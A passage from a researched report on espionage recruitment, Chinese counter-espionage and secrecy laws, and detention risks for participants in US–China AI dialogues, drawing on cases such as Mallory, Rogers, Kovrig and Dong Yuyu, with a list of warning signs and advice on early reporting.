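He did report the contact, but too late and dishonestly. Border officers in Chicago had searched him on his return in April and found $16,500 he hadn't declared. He then pressed a former colleague to arrange a meeting with a government agency, where he said he believed the men in Shanghai were spies. When the FBI interviewed him on 24 May, he claimed he had given the men only the two papers. He had brought the phone to demonstrate it, and was surprised that some of his secret messages were still on it. A jury convicted him in 2018. The judge set aside the counts of delivering the documents because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong court district, but the conspiracy conviction stood and Mallory was sentenced to 20 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*.

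John Rogers's case is closest to the experience of an ordinary academic guest, but the evidence is more disputed. Rogers was an economist and senior adviser at the Federal Reserve. He told Wong and Timiraos (2025) for *The Federal Reserve Economist Accused of Espionage for Beijing* that a man describing himself as a Chinese graduate student emailed him in May 2013, while Rogers was at a business forum in Shanghai. Rogers said he turned down the man's offer of payment but stayed in touch, and later accepted an all-expenses-paid trip to China.

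Prosecutors described a much more deliberate relationship. According to the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced*, Rogers secretly dealt from 2017 with Chinese intelligence operative Hummin Lee, whom he had met at a conference in China. He taught "classes" to Lee and his associates in hotel rooms and passed on information there that Lee had asked him to collect. In return he received university posts, money and help with his new wife, and he told investigators that he "owed everything" to Lee. A Chinese university paid him about $450,000 in 2023, two years after he left the Fed, according to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted*.

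In February 2026 a jury acquitted Rogers of conspiring to steal confidential data for Chinese intelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). It convicted him only of making false statements. Investigators had asked him in 2020 whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Fed, and he answered "Never". In July he was sentenced to 38 months in prison. The Justice Department's announcement of the sentence repeats the spying allegations but omits the acquittal. It is unclear from the verdict which part of the conspiracy charge the jurors doubted, and Lee may well have been an intelligence operative even if Rogers didn't commit that crime. But Rogers's sentence for lying about his contacts was more than twice as long as Yeo's for working as a Chinese agent.

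These cases can't show how often such approaches succeed, because people who ignore a strange email or turn down a request for a second report don't appear in court records.

### The official warnings of 2025 and 2026

Western agencies now describe this sequence as a routine method. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (April 2025) warned that foreign services, particularly China's, were posing online as consultancies, headhunters and think tanks. That November, Britain's security service, MI5, told members of Parliament that people working for the MSS were using LinkedIn to contact them "at scale", according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025). NDTV's *MI5 warns UK lawmakers of Chinese spies posing as headhunters on LinkedIn* reports that MI5 also advised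 caution about expenses-paid trips to China. That advice is harder for dialogue participants to follow because a Chinese host may legitimately offer to pay for their hotel.

The security services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint bulletin about Chinese military intelligence in June 2026. The American edition, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, lists academics and think-tank employees among the targets. Recruiters advertise a job, hold an online interview and ask for a trial report on a topic such as China's relations with another country. They then say the client needs "more privileged information", and usually move the conversation to an encrypted app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) explains that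 even a small unclassified detail can be useful when combined with more sensitive reporting.

A week later, US authorities seized 13 websites, saying suspected Chinese agents had used them to find people with security clearances. Most looked like consultancies, but two had the names of charities, the Gulf Peace Foundation and the Global Peace Foundation – Indonesia. The Justice Department says the recruiters used AI-generated photographs and confidentiality agreements to look genuine, and that they denied any foreign government was involved. Beijing has called such accusations "pure fabrication", according to Daily Maverick's *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). Most of the evidence for the warnings is secret, but Yeo admitted in court to doing almost exactly what the warnings describe.

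### Which Chinese institutes have intelligence ties?

The best-known is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large Beijing think tank that studies the United States more than any other subject. It has regularly taken part in US–China dialogues, including a long series on cybersecurity with the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

CICIR's tie to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) is well established. The Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), by a US intelligence office that analyzed public media, sets out the evidence. In 2009 *Liaowang*, a magazine published by China's state news agency, described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. Geng Huichang, the minister of state security at the time of the profile, had been CICIR's president in the early 1990s. David Shambaugh, an American scholar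 of China, wrote that the ministry provided most of CICIR's funding, though he thought its main customer was the Communist Party's top foreign-policy body. The profile also cites two Hong Kong magazines, but they are much weaker evidence because both tended to sensationalize and they gave conflicting accounts of CICIR's place in the ministry.

More recently, *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) calls CICIR an MSS bureau that does intelligence analysis, but warns that published accounts of the ministry's structure contradict each other. In its notes on translated CICIR articles, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has described CICIR both as a "bureau" of the ministry and as "affiliated with" it.

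The evidence about individual researchers is thinner. Apart from Geng, the Open Source Center found no senior MSS official who had worked at CICIR. Yet The Washington Times (2011), citing a CIA report, described CICIR's then president, Cui Liru, as a longtime MSS officer working undercover. The claim may rest on a remark by Shambaugh, quoted in the profile, that CICIR's leaders had "lengthy and shadowy careers in the intelligence service". He didn't elaborate. Participants can reasonably assume that a CICIR analyst's notes will reach the MSS, but not that the analyst is trying to recruit anyone.

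The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, by contrast, is a large and genuine research institution under the city government. In the Mallory affidavit, Green wrote that the FBI had assessed since at least 2014 that the Shanghai branch of the MSS used academy employees to spot and evaluate possible sources, and used the academy as cover for its own officers. The FBI hasn't published the basis for this assessment, although the man who paid Mallory claimed to work at the academy. Many of the academy's scholars probably have no part in this activity.

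Prosecutors made a similar accusation in 2022 about a "purported" Institute for International Studies at Ocean University of China, in Qingdao. According to the Justice Department, MSS officers posed as the institute's director and academics to approach American professors. One target was a former federal law enforcement officer who had become a professor of homeland security. No court appears to have tested these charges.

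Military ties are often easier to see. The Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University belong openly to the People's Liberation Army, and their scholars often attend in uniform. The China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS) has less obvious ties. In a 2002 survey of military think tanks, the scholars Bates Gill and James Mulvenon linked it to the army's intelligence department. The army has since reorganized, so the exact link may have changed. Despite the similar name, CIISS is separate from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which takes part in many AI dialogues.

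Screening people by institution therefore identifies only some of the risks. According to Green's affidavit, Chinese services also work through trusted academics and business people who are not intelligence officers. An officer can also print a false affiliation on a business card, so it is worth calling the institution to check that the person works there.

### Useful contacts or an influence operation?

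Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, argues that Western experts worried about stolen secrets but overlooked influence. His book *Spies and Lies* (2022) describes how China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) cultivated foreign scholars and officials for decades and encouraged them to believe that China would rise peacefully and perhaps liberalize. He told The Diplomat (*‘Spies and Lies’*, 2023) that one MSS bureau specialized in influencing elites and often recruited from the networks of friendly organizations and public figures that the Communist Party builds outside its own ranks.

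His most striking example is the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank. Joske says in The China Project's *How China’s state security controls its narrative in the West* that the forum's vice president, Ding Huisong, was a career MSS officer. Foreigners knew Ding as a scholar and a liberal reformer within the system. An American who took him for a candid insider was getting his view of Chinese politics from the intelligence service.

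An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a less secretive method that requires no spies. A Chinese body that co-hosts a conference gains a say in who speaks, so it can favor people who follow Beijing's line and screen out others. American hosts also choose their guests.

People who run dialogues generally know when a counterpart is connected to an intelligence service, and many value the dialogue for that connection. Joseph Biden, then vice president, met Cui at a round table in Beijing in 2011, and several ambassadors had visited CICIR before him. When the *Guardian* reported in 2012 that officials from both countries had taken part in cyber war games organized by CICIR and CSIS, James Lewis of CSIS said the think-tank format let them speak more freely. CICIR's work also reaches China's leaders. *China's think tanks* (Lee, 2020) describes an internal CICIR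 report from 2020 that warned Beijing of a wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak. A professor with no such connections might be more candid, but if only he hears a proposal for an AI incident hotline, it will probably have no effect.

The practitioners' argument is strongest when the aim is to get a message to the Chinese government or test a proposal, because it then hardly matters whether the Chinese participant is a scholar or an intelligence analyst. Joske's argument matters more when Americans rely on that participant to tell them what Chinese leaders privately think, because they can't easily check what they are told. Joske has shown that MSS officers posed as scholars, but it is much harder to show that they changed Western policy, because American governments had plenty of other reasons to trade with China and hope for reform. A delegation can reduce the risk of being misled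 by checking what it hears against Chinese documents and with people who weren't in the room.

### American recruitment and Chinese warnings

The United States openly recruits Chinese sources. In October 2024 the CIA published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it securely, and in May 2025 it released two videos urging Chinese officials to make contact. One showed a senior official who feared a purge, and the other showed a junior official tired of serving his bosses. China's foreign ministry condemned the campaign and promised "necessary measures". Anyone who responds risks prison or death. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources from 2010 to 2012.

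American agencies have also used academic settings. In *Spy Schools* (2017), the journalist Daniel Golden reported that the CIA secretly staged scientific conferences abroad so that its officers could meet Iranian nuclear scientists and persuade them to defect. He also described how an FBI agent pressed Dajin Peng, a China-born professor at the University of South Florida, to spy on China while his university was investigating him for misconduct. A Chinese security officer who has read about the Iranian operation has good reason to wonder who is funding a conference in a city such as Geneva, although the operation is not evidence about US–China dialogues.

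The MSS tells similar stories about Americans. In August 2023 it announced the case of a ministry employee it called Hao, who had studied in Japan. By its account, a US embassy official whom Hao met over a visa application took him to dinner, gave him presents and offered to pay him for help with a paper. The MSS says the official then introduced Hao to a colleague who worked for the CIA, and the colleague persuaded Hao to take a job in a central government ministry and supply information. Nobody outside the Chinese government can check this account, but the steps resemble those in the Yeo and Mallory cases.

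That same month the ministry opened a public account on WeChat, China's main messaging app. It has since repeatedly warned readers about foreign spies who pose as scholars or consultants and use conference invitations and paid research as bait. These warnings can make ordinary behavior look suspicious. An American who offers a Chinese researcher an honorarium for a background paper on AI regulation may have no hidden motive, but the offer resembles what the ministry has told people to report. Some Western think-tank work has led to detention, as it did for Michael Kovrig.

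The FBI may also interview Chinese guests. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that agents had interviewed Wu Baiyi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, when he came to Atlanta for an event at the Carter Center, and that he later lost his visa. Such an interview puts the guest in a difficult position at home, because his employer may stop him from traveling if he reports it, and hiding it will look worse than the interview itself if the MSS finds out.

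The FBI also sometimes contacts Americans returning from China, and agents may want to warn them or ask whom they met and what they heard. Like Chinese visitors, they may legally refuse to talk but may not lie. Describing a past trip is very different from agreeing to gather information on the next one. A professor who returns to Beijing with questions from the FBI is close to being the spy the MSS suspected he was, and he endangers his Chinese contacts as well as himself.

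### What to notice, and why to report it early

Most follow-up messages after a dialogue are innocent. Academics routinely commission papers, pay for travel and ask what their colleagues have heard. Participants should judge the request and not the nationality of the person making it, which would also have served them better with Yeo, a Singaporean. The following signs deserve attention, especially when several appear together:

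- Someone offers unusually good money for a short report, and won't name the client.
- The questions move from published work to internal debates, unreleased models or the views of particular officials.
- A new contact asks about debts, family or frustrations at work before there is any real friendship.
- He wants to switch to another app, gives the participant a phone or asks for secrecy.
- He proposes a private meeting in a hotel room, or a second trip that the dialogue's organizers don't know about.
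- The money comes from a stranger's account, in cash or in cryptocurrency.

A participant who sees these signs should stop replying, keep the messages and tell the organizer and the employer's security office. Some invitations are phishing, so the organizer may need to warn everyone on the guest list. In the United States, the FBI takes reports through its field offices and website, and clearance holders have their own reporting duties. People in China can report to the MSS through its hotline, 12339.

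Reporting a contact is much easier after one odd email, when a participant has nothing to explain, than after three paid reports, when he may have broken his employer's rules and, like the State Department employee, be afraid to tell anyone. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) notes that by the time people realize whom they are dealing with, they have often already shared information they otherwise wouldn't have. Early reporting also creates a dated record in the participant's own words, which may help if investigators come across the contact years later.

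Chinese law also gives people a reason to come forward. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, the authorities may choose not to pursue someone who was tricked or coerced into joining a foreign spy organization while abroad. To qualify, he must show remorse and promptly and truthfully report what happened to a Chinese embassy or, once home, to his employer or the security authorities. The authorities don't have to be lenient, so a Chinese participant takes a greater risk by reporting than an American usually does. Waiting is still likely to be worse, because other members of the delegation may already have reported the same conversation.

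## When can Chinese law treat a conversation about AI as espionage or a leak?

Chinese law can treat a conversation as espionage because of what someone said or whom they said it to. Giving a foreigner unpublished information about China's "national security and interests" can be a crime even if no intelligence service is involved. It can also be a crime to work with an "espionage organization", however trivial the information. Several of the best-known convictions seem to have depended on whom the defendant dealt with, so being careful about what one says reduces only part of the risk.

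### The Counter-Espionage Law

The official English version, China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), lists six kinds of espionage, two of which matter most for dialogues. One is joining an espionage organization or accepting a task from it or its agents. The other is stealing, "spying out", or illegally buying or supplying state secrets or intelligence, or any other documents, data or objects that bear on "national security or interests". The second kind applies to any foreign organization or person, so a think tank can commit espionage without working for a spy agency.

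The 2023 revision added the words about documents and data, and the law doesn't define national security or interests. *China's National Security Laws*, from the American research organization CNA, argues that the routine work of researchers and journalists could now count as espionage. The text allows that reading, but it still requires someone to steal the information, spy it out, buy it or illegally provide it. Spying out is the most worrying of these for a dialogue, because people can do it by asking questions.

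The new wording also affects long prison sentences less than it first appears, because China's Criminal Law sets those. That law's offense of obtaining or providing information for foreigners covers only state secrets and "intelligence", and usually carries five to ten years, with less for minor cases and more for the most serious. But "intelligence" is nearly as vague as the new wording. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined it as matters that concern national security and interests and that haven't been published or shouldn't be public. The court added that the lack of a secrecy stamp is no defense for someone who should have known a document was sensitive.

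Even if the conduct isn't a crime, state security officers can detain a person for up to 15 days and fine them up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. Under Article 66 of the text on China Daily's site, the MSS can order a foreigner to leave. A deported foreigner can't return for ten years, and the ministry's decision is final.

The MSS says that foreigners worry too much and that the law targets a very small number of illegal acts (Global Times, *National security authorities refute speculations*, 2023). But its own publicity describes some fairly ordinary academic work. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) describes Zhang, a postdoctoral researcher abroad who became a paid adviser to a foreign consulting firm because the questions were academic and in his field. He had once worked on a classified project, and he disclosed details of Chinese research. The ministry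 didn't punish him because he reported himself.

In September 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, called Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. This made questions about Chinese AI companies more sensitive, because an American who asks a Chinese engineer about chips is now asking about an industry the CIA has openly called a legitimate target. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), China's commerce ministry responded that China would use the Counter-Espionage Law and other measures to punish such acts.

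### State secrets and work secrets

*Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), translated by Lexis China, covers secrets about major policy decisions, diplomacy, economic and social development, and science and technology, as well as military plans. Communist Party secrets also count as state secrets if their disclosure could harm the state. The lowest of the three secrecy levels requires only that a leak would harm national security and interests.

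In principle, information becomes a state secret only after an authorized body classifies it, and a foreigner usually can't check whether this has happened. In an espionage case, the secrecy authorities decide whether the material was a state secret or intelligence, so the person who received it may first learn its status from an investigator.

The 2024 revision also refers to work secrets, meaning information that a state body produces or obtains in its work that isn't a state secret but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. An early draft of an AI regulation could easily qualify. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the work-secret rules mainly bind government bodies and their staff, who already had to keep such secrets under a 2005 law. Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, was similarly calm about the revision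 as a whole. In a CNBC report carried by NBC Chicago, he described many of the changes as updates for new technology and style.

The revision probably didn't create many new crimes for foreigners, but it matters more to Chinese participants, because professors often advise ministries and see drafts in confidence. Dang's *China rolls out strict new measures for government sector* reported that rules issued later in 2024 also required officials to draw up lists of secrets and tightened screening and travel limits for people who handle them. An invited professor may therefore have to decline a trip for reasons he can't explain.

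A very small leak can lead to years in custody. Cheng Lei, an Australian who presented business news on Chinese state television, spent more than three years in custody for illegally supplying state secrets overseas. After her release in 2023, she said she had sent a friend at a foreign news agency details from a government report a few minutes before the embargo ended. The MSS said she had broken a confidentiality agreement with her employer.

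### Data, technology and trade secrets

Two laws from 2021 govern what a Chinese host may send abroad. The Data Security Law restricts exports of "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Regulators said in 2024 that organizations needn't treat data as important when exporting it unless the authorities have told them it is or announced it publicly. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval, so a Chinese co-host would need approval to give the FBI meeting records stored in China.

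The Personal Information Protection Law applies to organizers' guest lists. Before a Beijing university sends a participant's passport scan and CV to a think tank in Washington, it generally has to tell the participant how the documents will be handled and may need separate consent. Larger transfers can require an official security assessment, a standard contract or certification.

Small dialogues will seldom need these formal steps. In describing draft rules for organizations that hold relatively little personal data, Mayer Brown (2026) listed exemptions for transfers required by a contract with the person and for non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. Booking a participant's flight should usually fit the contract exemption. The final rules took effect on 1 September 2026 and also simplified notice and consent, according to the University of Hong Kong's *PIPL China Simplifies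 Compliance for Small-Scale Personal Information Handlers* (2026). These exemptions and simplifications do not apply to "important data".

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In 2020 it added some AI techniques, including personalized recommendation based on data analysis. A company needs preliminary approval before it begins substantive negotiations to export a restricted technology. The rules define export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, so they apply more clearly to a joint research project than to a dinner conversation. But a separate Export Control Law, in force since 2020, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American deemed-export rule. It covers a Chinese citizen who gives controlled items, including technical data, to a foreigner.

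Three changes in 2026 widened Chinese control over technology and data. Since January, the Cybersecurity Law has covered any conduct abroad that harms China's cybersecurity, not only attacks on critical infrastructure (Library of Congress, 2026). This matters for a dialogue only if it includes testing somebody's systems. On 1 June, new trade-secret rules came into force that explicitly protect data and algorithms. *New Chinese trade secret regulations take effect* (Cheng, 2026) reports that they require access controls and audit records for cross-border collaboration. Since July, the government has also had a security review for Chinese investments abroad, which *Beijing asserts control over China’s offshore tech transfers with landmark law* (Jennings, 2026) links to tighter control of technology leaving the country. That review concerns companies' deals. The trade-secret rules matter more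 to a company researcher at a dialogue, because they give his employer a reason to record what he shares.

### Rules for foreign nonprofits

The Foreign NGO Law, in force since 2017, expressly covers think tanks. According to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a foreign nonprofit that wants to hold an event in mainland China can either register a permanent office or run a temporary activity of up to a year with a qualified Chinese partner. To register an office, it first needs a government-approved sponsor. For a temporary activity, the partner has to file with the police at least 15 days before the activity starts. The temporary filing will be easier for most dialogues.

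The law bans foreign nonprofits from political activities but doesn't define them, so people who meet to draft policy recommendations can't be sure whether the ban covers their work. Police can stop an unfiled activity and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to ten days. Chinese citizens may not take money from an unfiled foreign nonprofit for activities in the mainland, so an organizer that doesn't file also puts its local speakers at risk if it pays them.

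Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, or between scientific research institutes, come under separate rules. Stanford and Tsinghua may therefore be able to hold a joint workshop without an NGO filing, but a Washington think tank hosting the same workshop would probably need one.

China used this law to discredit Michael Kovrig. Two days after state security detained him in December 2018, a foreign ministry spokesman said that his employer, the International Crisis Group, wasn't registered in China and that its staff would be breaking the law if they worked there. Prosecutors later charged him with a much more serious crime, but the missing registration gave Beijing an argument against him when it was first asked about the case.

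Some local governments now want more foreign nonprofits. Morgan Lewis counts 728 registered offices as of March 2026; 62 opened in 2025, the most in five years. Lin-gang, a special zone in Shanghai, can itself sponsor economic and technology groups, and it reimburses half the cost of some events, up to 2 million yuan. An AI safety organization might qualify, though a subsidy from the Shanghai authorities could be hard to explain to officials in Washington.

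### Three questions to a Chinese researcher

Suppose an American visitor at a workshop in Beijing talks with a researcher from a state-funded lab who also advises a ministry. The visitor asks about the lab's published safety tests, then about its computing capacity, then about a draft regulation that the ministry hasn't published.

| Question | Laws that may affect the visitor | Laws that may affect the researcher |
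|---|---|---|
| How did you run the tests in your paper? | Probably none while the talk stays with the paper | Trade-secret or secrecy law, if the answer includes what the paper left out |
| How many AI chips do you have? | Counter-Espionage Law; trade-secret law | The same two laws; work-secret rules; Data Security Law if the figures are "important data" |
| What does the ministry's draft say? | Counter-Espionage Law; the crime of obtaining secrets or intelligence for foreigners | State Secrets Law; work-secret rules; the crime of providing secrets or intelligence to foreigners |

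The published tests are the safest subject, because published facts don't fit the court's definition of intelligence. The risk increases if the visitor asks for the unpublished prompts that made a model misbehave, and the researcher may not know who has to approve the answer.

A computing capacity figure that a lab hasn't published can reveal whether American chip controls are working and how the lab gets around them, even though the subject sounds like small talk among engineers and many labs boast about it. If the lab treats the number as confidential and it has commercial value, it probably meets the definition of a trade secret in Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026). Since 2021, the Criminal Law has also made it a specific offense to obtain or supply trade secrets for foreigners, punishable by up to five years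 in prison in ordinary cases. The visitor could instead ask how computing limits affect safety work in general.

The ministry draft is dangerous for both of them, but more so for the researcher, because he has a duty to protect it and can't claim he didn't know where it came from. If he only summarizes it aloud, an investigator would have to prove what he said, whereas a file he sends leaves evidence on the visitor's phone. She can also be detained for ten days just for possessing a document that turns out to be a state secret, so she should refuse any copy he offers.

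### Convictions over contacts

Hideji Suzuki's work was much like a dialogue organizer's. He ran a Japan–China youth exchange association and knew many Communist Party officials. In July 2016 officers detained him in Beijing, where he had gone to arrange a symposium. In May 2019 a court sentenced him to six years in prison for spying and fined him 50,000 yuan, The Japan Times (2019) reported.

Suzuki says the case came from a meal at which he asked a Chinese guest about Jang Song-thaek, the uncle whom North Korea's leader had just executed. He told NPR, in an interview broadcast by KALW (2023), that the guest was a diplomat, that they discussed only facts already in the Japanese press, and that the man said he didn't know anything. The Japan Times (2023) describes the guest as an academic. China hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't verify Suzuki's account or determine whether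 the guest was a diplomat or an academic.

Suzuki also admits that he met Japanese intelligence officers, though he denies working for them. It therefore seems less likely that the case rested only on the question about North Korea, because prosecutors could present an ordinary question as a task from those officers. An American who has briefed the FBI or CIA on earlier trips to China could face the same accusation, even if the briefing was innocent.

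Dong Yuyu, a senior editor at the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, had met Japanese and American diplomats openly for two decades. Officers arrested him in February 2022 during lunch with a Japanese diplomat in Beijing. They questioned the diplomat for a few hours and released him, according to an AFP report on Space War. A court convicted Dong of espionage in November 2024 and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

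The Dong family's *Family Statement on Dong Yuyu’s Verdict and Sentencing* (2024) is the main public account of the judgment, which the judges read aloud but didn't give to Dong's lawyers. It says the court named the Japanese embassy as an "espionage organization" and the then ambassador, Hideo Tarumi, as one of its agents. The family adds that the authorities had suggested Dong's fellowships at foreign universities, including Harvard, were payment for his services.

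The family isn't neutral, but its lawyers heard the ruling and its account is specific. Beijing's public response was much vaguer. Radio Free Asia's *China jails journalist Dong Yuyu for 7 years for ‘spying’* (2024) reported that the foreign ministry complained of foreigners doing things "inconsistent with their status in China". But China expelled none of the diplomats the court called spies, as Dong's son pointed out in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Son of jailed Chinese journalist Dong Yuyu says espionage conviction ‘purely political’*.

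Dong lost his appeal in November 2025, and the court gave no reasons. A year later, the authorities ordered him back to prison labor weeks after surgeons removed a cancerous tumor from his lung, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China orders journalist Dong Yuyu to resume prison labor* (2026). Tuttle reported in late November, in *Two years after sentencing in China, Dong Yuyu, NF ’07, remains consigned* (2026), that Dong's family says the work is heavy.

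This is the most important precedent for Chinese participants in AI dialogues. If a court can treat an embassy as an espionage organization, it can treat lunch with an embassy's science attaché as contact with a spy. Track 1.5 meetings deliberately put serving foreign officials in the same room as Chinese scholars. Dong had also annoyed the authorities for years by calling for political reform, which may explain why they chose him over many others who had similar lunches. The court's reasoning would also apply to a cautious computer scientist, though she is a less likely target.

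Chinese authorities detained an employee of Astellas, a Japanese drug company, in March 2023 and formally arrested him in October. In July 2025 a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for "espionage activities", Japan's ambassador told reporters. China has said very little about the case and hasn't made the evidence public. Its foreign ministry spokesman said, in an AFP report on Solar Daily, that foreigners who obey the law have nothing to worry about, but they can't apply that advice without knowing what the man did.

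### Michael Kovrig's 1,019 days

Kovrig's job was to interview people in China about foreign policy. State security officers detained him on 10 December 2018, nine days after Canada arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States. They detained another Canadian, the businessman Michael Spavor, the same day.

Chinese officials accused Kovrig of collecting intelligence through contacts in China and named Spavor as an important source. Prosecutors charged Kovrig in June 2020 with spying out state secrets and intelligence for foreigners. The court tried him in closed session in March 2021 and never announced a verdict. He flew home on 24 September 2021, hours after Meng reached a deal with American prosecutors and left Canada. The Chinese government said it had released the two men on bail for health reasons after they confessed in writing.

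The timing makes it hard to believe that this was an ordinary criminal case, and Canada and its allies called it hostage diplomacy. But Spavor later alleged that Kovrig had passed information from him to Canada and its intelligence partners without his knowledge. Canada reached a settlement with Spavor in 2024. Kovrig denies spying and says his earlier reporting as a diplomat was open and proper. Even if he is right, a contact may not realize how widely a friendly conversation can be reported, and Chinese investigators may not distinguish diplomatic reporting from espionage.

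A private researcher from a US ally therefore went to prison over a dispute unrelated to his research. Speaking carefully would probably not have protected him. An American planning a trip should check relations between the two governments that month, especially whether the United States or a close ally has just arrested a prominent Chinese citizen.

### What happens in custody

A case can begin with a summons. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, officers may question the person summoned for up to eight hours, or 24 in a complex case, and the person must answer truthfully. Officers should promptly tell the family the reason for the summons, unless they think this would hinder the investigation. State security can also inspect devices and stop a suspect from leaving the country.

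If officers suspect someone of a crime against national security, they can move that person to residential surveillance at a designated location, a form of custody outside the normal jails that can last up to six months. The person is usually held in a guarded room that the authorities choose, not at home. The authorities have to notify the family within 24 hours if they can reach them, but don't have to say where the person is. Two days in this custody count as one day of a later prison sentence.

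Suzuki spent seven months in such a room, a month more than the law appears to allow. He told Asia Business Daily that thick curtains covered the windows and the lights stayed on all night (*Why Has China Detained 17 Japanese Nationals for 8 Years?*). Kovrig has described nearly six months of solitary confinement, with interrogations of six to nine hours a day. Dong spent half a year in a secret location (Feng, 2024, *China sentences veteran journalist on espionage charges*). Interrogators want a confession at this stage, and the suspect has almost nobody to advise him.

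In a national security case, a lawyer needs the investigators' permission to see a client until the case goes to prosecutors. Formal arrest usually follows residential surveillance, and the investigation can then run for several more months before prosecutors decide on charges. Courts hear cases about state secrets in private. Dong waited 33 months from detention to verdict, and Suzuki waited 34. Dong's family could hire its own lawyers, who visited him once a month, but by the time of his son's interview, his wife and son hadn't seen him for three and a half years.

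Americans have extra protection under the US–China consular convention of 1980, which requires the Chinese authorities to notify the nearest US consulate within four days of detaining an American, whether or not the detainee asks. A consular officer can visit within two days of that notice and about once a month afterwards. The convention also lets consular officers attend the trial, but a court may still keep them out in a secrets case. The Beijing court kept Canadian diplomats out of Kovrig's trial, and Canada said this broke its consular agreement with China.

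Dual nationals may not get consular visits. China doesn't recognize dual nationality, and under its law a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and becomes an American automatically loses Chinese citizenship. The harder cases are people China still considers citizens, such as many Hong Kong residents with foreign passports and some children born abroad to Chinese parents. When the United States and China concluded their consular convention, they agreed in an exchange of notes that someone who enters on an American passport with a valid Chinese visa counts as American for consular access. A Chinese-born American should therefore never enter on an old Chinese passport or a Chinese travel permit, even if it is quicker.

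In 2020, a Chinese court sentenced Gui Minhai, a Swedish bookseller born in China, to ten years in prison for illegally providing intelligence overseas. The court said he had applied to restore his Chinese citizenship. Sweden still regarded him as Swedish but couldn't get regular access to him. A Chinese citizen with an American green card has even less protection, because the convention doesn't cover him.

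### What Washington can do

Any detained American can receive consular visits, but the US government makes a larger effort if the secretary of state decides that the detention is "wrongful". The Levinson Act of 2020 lists the criteria, which include credible evidence of innocence and signs that the foreign state wants concessions. If the secretary decides that a detention is wrongful, the case goes to a special presidential envoy, who can negotiate for the person's release. The act also covers green-card holders with significant ties to the United States. The secretary's decision is discretionary and can take years.

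Prisoner exchanges have freed Americans imprisoned in China. In May 2023 a Chinese court sentenced John Leung, an elderly American who lived in Hong Kong, to life in prison for espionage (Hong Kong Free Press, *China jails US citizen for life on espionage charges*, 2023). He came home in November 2024 with two other Americans, in a deal that also freed Chinese prisoners in the United States. The State Department then softened its travel warning for China. Critics argue that such exchanges also give states a reason to detain more foreigners.

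An executive order of September 2025 lets the secretary of state label a country a "state sponsor of wrongful detention", which can lead to sanctions and restrictions on using US passports to go there. Officials said they would consider China, but Washington doesn't appear to have applied the label to it. If it did, American participants could need special permission to attend dialogues in China, so organizers might have to move every dialogue out of the country.

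### How often do scholars get into trouble?

The best figures come from *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019), a survey of foreign scholars of China. About 9 percent had been "invited to tea", a euphemism for an interview with the authorities, in the previous ten years. Of those who did archival research, 26 percent reported being denied access by an archive. About 5 percent reported trouble getting a visa. Greitens and Truex called such experiences rare but real.

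These percentages are shares of scholars, not of trips, so they don't give the risk of a single trip. A scholar who visited China 20 times in ten years and was informally questioned by the authorities once counts the same as someone who had trouble on her only visit. Most of the pressures the survey asked about were also much milder than arrest.

The researchers wrote to 1,967 social scientists in North America, Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong, and 562 completed the survey, according to Inside Higher Ed. Bad experiences may have made people more eager or more afraid to reply. The sample had no scholars in mainland China and no AI engineers.

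The survey's age is a bigger problem. Truex recalls in *Researching China in Hard Times* that it dates from spring 2018, before Kovrig's detention, the pandemic and the revised espionage and secrecy laws. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026) describes a "significant contraction" of access since then and signs of self-censorship among scholars in China. The 9 percent figure may therefore be too low for people doing similar research today, although fewer visits could mean fewer incidents.

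Arrests are also hard to count. The Japan Times found 17 Japanese citizens detained in China on spying or similar charges between 2015 and early 2023, a small number given how many Japanese travel there on business. No public case concerns a remark at a US–China AI dialogue, but families and governments sometimes keep quiet in the hope of an early release. Ian Stones, a British businessman, disappeared in China in 2018 and was sentenced in 2022 to five years for illegally obtaining intelligence for foreigners. His case became public only in January 2024, when a newspaper reported it and Beijing confirmed it, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China says it jailed British national for 5 years in 2022* (2024).

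## Who can be stopped from leaving China?

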